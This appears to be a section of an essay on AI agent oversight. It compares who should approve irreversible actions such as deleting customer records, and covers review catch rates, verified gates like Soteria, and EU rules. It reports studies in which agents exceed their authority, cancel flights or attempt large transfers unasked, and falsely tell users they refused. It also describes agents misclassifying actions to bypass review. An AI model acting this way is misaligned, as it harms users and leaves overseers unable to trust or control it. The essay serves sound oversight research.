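Adding a routine prompt after auto mode would barely improve the catch rate. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so using both raises the rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the two checks' false alarms are independent, the prompt also blocks another 9% of the harmless deletions, and the expected value falls from 5.3 to 4.1.

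The company should therefore ask a person about far fewer actions. If a harmful command costs 500 and each check costs 0.5, even a perfect reviewer isn't worth using for commands that do harm less than once in 1,000 times. Asking less often also leaves people with more attention for the remaining prompts.

If auto mode's fast filter flags an irreversible action and the reasoned check then clears it, a person should still review it. With the rates from Anthropic's early evaluation, a deletion that is flagged and then cleared has a 6.3% chance of being harmful, which is higher than before any review, while one that the filter allows has a 0.4% chance. For most other commands, having fewer interruptions justifies letting such cases through. The figures depend on very few missed actions, so a company would need to measure the rates on its own work.

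People should also make the decision when the stakes are high enough. If the loss from a harmful deletion would exceed about 1,460, auto mode's approval doesn't reduce the risk enough to go ahead, even with its 89% catch rate. Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and its documentation warns against using auto mode "as a replacement for review on sensitive operations". This advice is consistent with the 13.6% figure only if users do more than click to approve. For example, someone who reads ten of the matching rows has a 98% chance of seeing a placeholder date.

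The prompt that the user sees after repeated blocks should show why the reviewer blocked the action and what the action would change. This matters because Yan's participants approved almost half of the overreaching actions that a model had correctly referred to them. Claude Code is stricter about a few kinds of action, such as sending private data outside the company. Its reviewer has instructions never to approve these, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

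Planning is another good time to ask a person. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that developers also oversee agents before they act, by setting limits and planning with them. When the mail-order company approves the plan, an employee could write down that it should delete 8,000 inactive customers. If a trial on a copy of the data later deletes 12,000, the prompt can show both numbers and the 4,000 rows dated 1 January 1970, so the employee doesn't have to find the mistake in the command.

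## Who or what should hold the gate?

An employee who sees that a trial run deleted 12,000 customers instead of 8,000 can stop the real deletion. But the mail-order company first has to decide that an employee will make this decision, and not the agent, a second model or a program. Five tests help to compare them:

- *Knowledge.* Does the gate holder know the facts that make the action harmful or harmless?
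- *Independence.* Would it notice a mistake that the agent has made?
- *Incentive.* Does it gain by letting actions through?
- *Speed.* How long does the agent have to wait?
- *Accountability.* Who answers for the harm if the decision is wrong?

In the table, the user is the person who gives the agent its task, and the operator is the organization that runs the agent and sets its permissions.

| Gate holder | Knowledge | Independence | Incentive to approve | Speed | Accountability |
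|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Knows its own plan best | None | Strong, if training rewarded finished tasks | Immediate | None |
| A second model | Only what the system shows it | Partial, since models can share blind spots | Depends on its training | Seconds | None |
| A verified program | Only what its rules and world model cover | High, if people check the rules | None | Usually very fast | Falls on whoever adopted the rules |
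| The user | Knows the purpose, often not the details | High, unless all the information comes from the agent | Wants the job finished | Seconds to days | Partial |
| The operator | Knows the systems and the company's rules | High | Saves money with fewer interruptions | Slow for single actions, immediate for standing rules | Usually the greatest |
| People affected | Know what they would lose | High | Little | Slow, and usually nobody asks them | None, though they bear the harm |

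### The agent itself

An agent knows more about its plan than anyone else does. It has read the files and chosen the next steps, while a reviewer may see only the proposed command. No outside check covers everything. Claude Code's auto mode, for instance, doesn't review edits inside a project. And when an agent decides by itself to hold back, nobody else has to spend time on the decision.

However, agents aren't yet reliable at holding back. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. In each pair, the agent should complete one task but refuse or ask about the other, which differs by a single change to the instruction, the data or the tools. For example, a file's label might give its version as 2024 while the official register gives 2025. A model gets credit only if it handles both tasks correctly, so always acting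 or always refusing scores zero. Acting at random with probability p scores p(1 − p), which is at most 25%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, getting 59.5% of pairs right, nearly tied with Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. The average was 45.7%. On average, the models went ahead with 81% of the tasks they should have completed, but held back on only 59% of the others. They were best at detecting that they lacked a necessary tool (67% of pairs) and worst at detecting conflicting evidence (28%). The placeholder dates would be a conflict of this kind if the agent also looked at the acquired shop's orders.

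A good gate holder would be more careful with actions that change something, but these models weren't. When they should have held back, they refused or asked in 63% of tasks that involved a change and 62% of tasks that involved only a report. Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it were contradictory. Three tried to send a $5 million bank transfer, which failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money. In 115 runs, the agent went ahead and then told the user that it had refused.

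An agent can also exceed its authority without doing any damage, as when a user asks which emails to delete and the agent deletes a few advertisements itself. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens, using 286 tasks developed from 44 real cases. Each task specifies the user's instruction, what counts as finishing, and which actions would exceed the agent's authority. In one, a user asks the agent to find the cause of a programming error and consult a forum, and the agent would exceed its authority by posting there from the user's account. The test environment doesn't block such actions, and a simulated user answers any questions the agent asks.

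The researchers ran every task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, totaling 6,864 runs. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of them. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in its best configuration to 26.6% for GLM 5.3 in its worst. Because the tasks recreate situations in which agents have overstepped before, 19.2% isn't an estimate of how often agents overstep in everyday work. The true rate on these tasks may be higher, since the researchers counted only the actions they had listed beforehand.

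Agents overstepped almost as often at high reasoning effort (19.1%) as at low effort (19.3%). In matched tasks, ordinary pressures led agents to overstep more often (23.5%) than planted malicious instructions did (17.6%). Agents that asked the user something before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. This doesn't prove that asking prevented overstepping, because the agents chose when to ask. More than a third of the overstepping came in tasks where it did no direct harm, so a gate that only predicts harm would let it through.

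Newer models are much better at holding back when their tool results include a reason to. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) tested agents on requests such as cancelling a flight reservation when two reservations matched the name. When the search displayed one reservation but gave the number of matches as two, 36 earlier models went ahead 54% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra always opened the second reservation and never went ahead. But when the search returned only the first match, with no sign of another, those three went ahead in 93% to 100% of runs.

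The researchers prove that if any agent's tools return the same results in a safe situation and a dangerous one, the agent is equally likely to act in both until it asks someone. An agent that sees only the last-order column has this limit, however careful it is.

An agent should therefore always be able to refuse an action, but its approval alone shouldn't be enough to execute an action that nobody can undo. Its refusals help even when someone else holds the gate. If an agent held back from 59% of harmful actions and a reviewer caught 89% of the rest, 4.5% would get through, instead of the 11% that would get past the reviewer alone. The true figure would probably be higher, because the harmful actions that an agent fails to recognize may also be harder for the reviewer to catch.

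### A program that proves an action safe

A second model is more independent than the agent, especially if it comes from another developer and doesn't read the agent's explanations. But auto mode's catch rate varied widely between tests, and a good average guarantees nothing about a new kind of action. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a gate that would provide a guarantee. It has three parts:

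- The *world model* takes a mathematical form and includes what is uncertain.
- The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Nobody needs to understand how the AI works internally, because the verifier can check its outputs. Nobody has to trust the system that finds the proof either, because a few hundred lines of human-written code can check the proof, even if finding it takes a powerful AI.

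As with a shield, the guarantee is only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from level 0 (none) to level 5 (a specification that holds in every possible world). A trained black-box simulator, such as the language models in current predictive guardrails, is at level 1. Level 3 requires human experts to audit the whole model. Dalrymple and colleagues also show how to allow for model errors. If the probability that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a plan proven safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.1%, this lower bound is 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000.

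Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, look for a limit on the risk when the gate doesn't know which theory of the world is right. They imagine a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. A majority vote could be wrong, but the true risk can't exceed the estimate of the most worried member. Some members are less credible than others, so the gate first excludes those whose theories have become too improbable:

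1. It updates the probability of each theory using the data so far.
2. It ranks the theories from most to least probable.
3. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those above it.
4. It finds the highest risk of harm that any remaining theory predicts, and refuses the action if this is above a set limit.

Suppose α is smaller than δ times the probability that the true theory had at the start. Then, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the gate never excludes the true theory, and

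P(harm | true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm | theory) among the theories it keeps.

The mail-order company might consider three theories about its customer table:

| Theory | Probability | Risk of harm from the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| All the last-order dates are real | 97% | 0% |
| Some are placeholders | 2.5% | 50% |
| Most are placeholders | 0.5% | 100% |

The average risk is 1.75%, just below the 2% at which deleting stops being worthwhile, so a gate that averages the theories would approve the deletion. With α = 0.02, the cautious gate keeps the second theory, because 2.5% is more than 0.02 × 99.5%, and excludes the third. It therefore estimates the risk at 50% and blocks the deletion.

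A real guarantee would require a much smaller α. If the true theory started with a probability of 1% and the company wants to be 95% sure of keeping it, α must be below 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. The gate would then also keep the third theory and any other with a probability of about 0.05% or more. It would block any action that is dangerous according to even one of these far-fetched theories.

Bengio and colleagues found this trade-off in a small simulated game. An agent repeatedly chose among ten options with unknown payoffs, and a payoff above a threshold caused an explosion. The gate blocked almost every choice when α was close to 0. It seldom blocked anything when α was close to 1, and explosions were common. At values in between, it performed about as well as a gate that averaged the theories, so the experiment doesn't show a practical advantage over averaging.

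The guarantee also fails if the true theory isn't among the candidates. If none of them includes placeholder dates, even the highest risk estimate may be too low. Bengio and colleagues also list several unsolved problems, including how to calculate the probabilities for realistic theories and how to stop an agent from exploiting errors in the risk estimate.

### Soteria, a working case

Verification already works for agents that follow written procedures. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, built a system for tasks such as changing airline reservations and processing returns for a shop:

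1. A language model translates the company's policy into formal rules, and people check and correct them. One rule allows the agent to cancel a reservation only after a check has confirmed that the customer hasn't yet flown any part of it.
2. For each request, a language model writes a plan in a small programming language, with every tool call and the conditions for making it.
3. A verifier called Dafny checks that each call meets its tool's requirements, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path through it obeys the rules. If a check fails, the model repairs the plan, with up to eight retries.
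4. While the agent works, a monitor checks each call against the rules and blocks violations. The plan shows the agent what it can do instead.

Agents using Soteria committed no recorded violations in tests of four models on 207 tasks each. Without a guardrail, Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule in 18% of the airline tasks. Soteria also helped agents finish their tasks. With Soteria, Opus completed 88.0% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56.0% under the best competing method. For the retail tasks, the figures were 90.4% and 46.5%.

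The absence of violations proves less than it seems to, because the monitor enforced the same rules that defined a violation. He and colleagues corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results, which shows that a first version can easily be wrong. Most of the protection came from the monitor rather than the proofs. With verified plans but no monitor, GPT-5.4-mini still committed 12 violations on the airline tasks, partly because an agent can depart from its plan.

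Soteria doesn't always help agents finish more work. On a third set of tasks, which involved files and documents, Opus completed 30.2% without a guardrail and 18.6% with Soteria. Opus broke a rule in most of its unguarded successes, though, so without the guardrail it completed only 11.6% of tasks without a violation.

### Are the rules and the world model the hard part?

Critics of verified gates object that the proof is easier to produce than the world model and the definition of harm it depends on. The world may be too complex to model accurately, and nobody has a formal definition of "harm". An easily measured substitute for harm may also stop being a good measure once a capable agent optimizes for it (Goodhart's law). Yu (2026) adds in the survey *Towards Safe World Models* that accurate predictions aren't enough to make a world model safe, because errors can also enter through its observations,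 its memory, or the way a planner uses its predictions.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer three replies to objections about the world model. First, the model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee without making it worthless. Second, an AI that could carry out complicated plans against humanity would need an accurate model of the world, so such models must be possible by the time that AI exists. Third, every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit.

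The second reply applies to deliberate harm by a very capable AI but not to accidents, such as when an agent wiped a live database through Prisma because it was wrong about the state of the world. The third reply is stronger, since people can inspect an explicit assumption such as "the last-order column is accurate", but someone still has to think to question it.

Dalrymple and colleagues respond to doubts about specifications by arguing that other approaches to AI safety also need them, that AI can help write and criticize them, and that many useful ones are narrow. For example, a specification might require that nobody can log in to a computer without the right credentials, or that a DNA synthesizer can't make certain pathogens. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) suggests that agents could learn world models that a verifier can analyse, and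 keep correcting them as they work. It cites early results for parts of this idea, but a complete system is still a proposal.

Soteria avoids much of the difficulty because its rules mostly concern procedure. He and colleagues needed only a few hours per domain to write 24 to 41 of them. A similar rule for the mail-order company might allow a deletion only after a trial on a copy has removed no more rows than an employee approved in the plan. This rule would stop the deletion of 12,000 rows even if nobody had foreseen placeholder dates, but the agent could still delete 8,000 of the wrong customers without breaking it.

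### Which people?

Companies often promise that a human stays in control without saying which human. The employee who gives the instruction knows what it was for, but may not know how the acquired shop stores its dates. The company controls the agent's credentials and backups and can set rules that no employee can waive. Nobody asks the 4,000 active customers, who are the only people who know that they are still ordering.

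The company and its customers also have different interests. In the earlier example, deleting after a clean simulation was worthwhile for the company, but not once the customers' losses were counted. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that society should ideally set the acceptable level of risk through collective deliberation. For a database, the company can more simply write to all 12,000 people and give them 30 days to object. This effectively gives each customer a veto over the deletion of their own record, though only if the message reaches them.

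Whoever has the power to prevent the harm should be accountable for it. If an approval prompt shows an employee only a delete command and the employee clicks "approve", the company can blame the employee for a mistake that the prompt didn't reveal. But the company chose the prompt, the permissions and the backups, so it should bear most of the responsibility.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will soon require developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, override or ignore that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of their tendency to rely on the system too much. In general, Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Two people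 must normally confirm a match from such a system before anyone acts on it.

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed it. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, it will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that is part of a regulated product. An agent that tidies a customer database probably doesn't count as high-risk, so the company will still have to choose its own gate holder.

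Microsoft published a draft of similar principles, Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, in September 2026. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026) reports that the 37-page draft is meant to guide model development from 2027.

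The ranking addresses a real weakness, the agent's incentive to approve its own actions. But Microsoft hadn't yet used the draft in training, so there is no evidence of how well its models will follow it. Even a model that obeys people perfectly could delete the 4,000 customers, because the employee asked it to delete old records and neither of them knows about the dates.

### Dividing authority by reversibility and reach

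It makes sense to divide authority over the gate because no single holder suits every action. One way is to assign each action based on how easily someone can undo it and how many other people or systems it affects.

| | Affects only the user's own work | Affects other people or systems |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | The agent decides | The agent decides, and the system notifies the others |
| Hard or impossible to undo | The user decides, with evidence of the effects | The operator's rules must allow it, an informed person approves it, and those affected get notice where possible |

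The right gate holder depends on whether the agent can undo the action. An agent can take thousands of small steps that it can undo, and the gate holder for these mainly needs to be fast. For the few steps it can't undo, the gate holder's independence and accountability matter more than its speed.

Someone has to classify each action before anyone knows who should decide on it, and this is the weak point. If the agent classifies its own actions, it effectively holds the gate, because it can call a deletion reversible and go ahead. Even an honest agent can choose the wrong row of the table, as the agent using Prisma would have.

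Suppose the company relies on Hossain and colleagues' best-informed reviewers, whose 75.8% catch rate made each deletion worth 2.0 on average. If a fifth of all deletions skip review because someone has wrongly classified them as reversible, the overall catch rate falls to 61%, even though the reviewers are as good as before, and the average value falls to −1.5. The company would then do better to refuse every deletion.

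Classifying an action as reversible can also make agents less careful. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues told 13 of the earlier models that they could undo an action and gave them a tool to do so. Models that had held back now acted more often. Twelve models had runs in which they went ahead despite a second matching record, but 11 of them mentioned the problem to the user in no more than half of those runs. The software should therefore send the notifications itself.

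The operator can reduce these problems by classifying tools before the agent uses them. Since even people who know the rules can disagree about a tool's class, a program should also check facts when the agent is about to act. It can count the rows or recipients affected and confirm that a recent backup can be restored. It should also add up related actions. Otherwise, an agent could delete 12,000 customers one at a time, and each deletion would look too small to need a person's approval.
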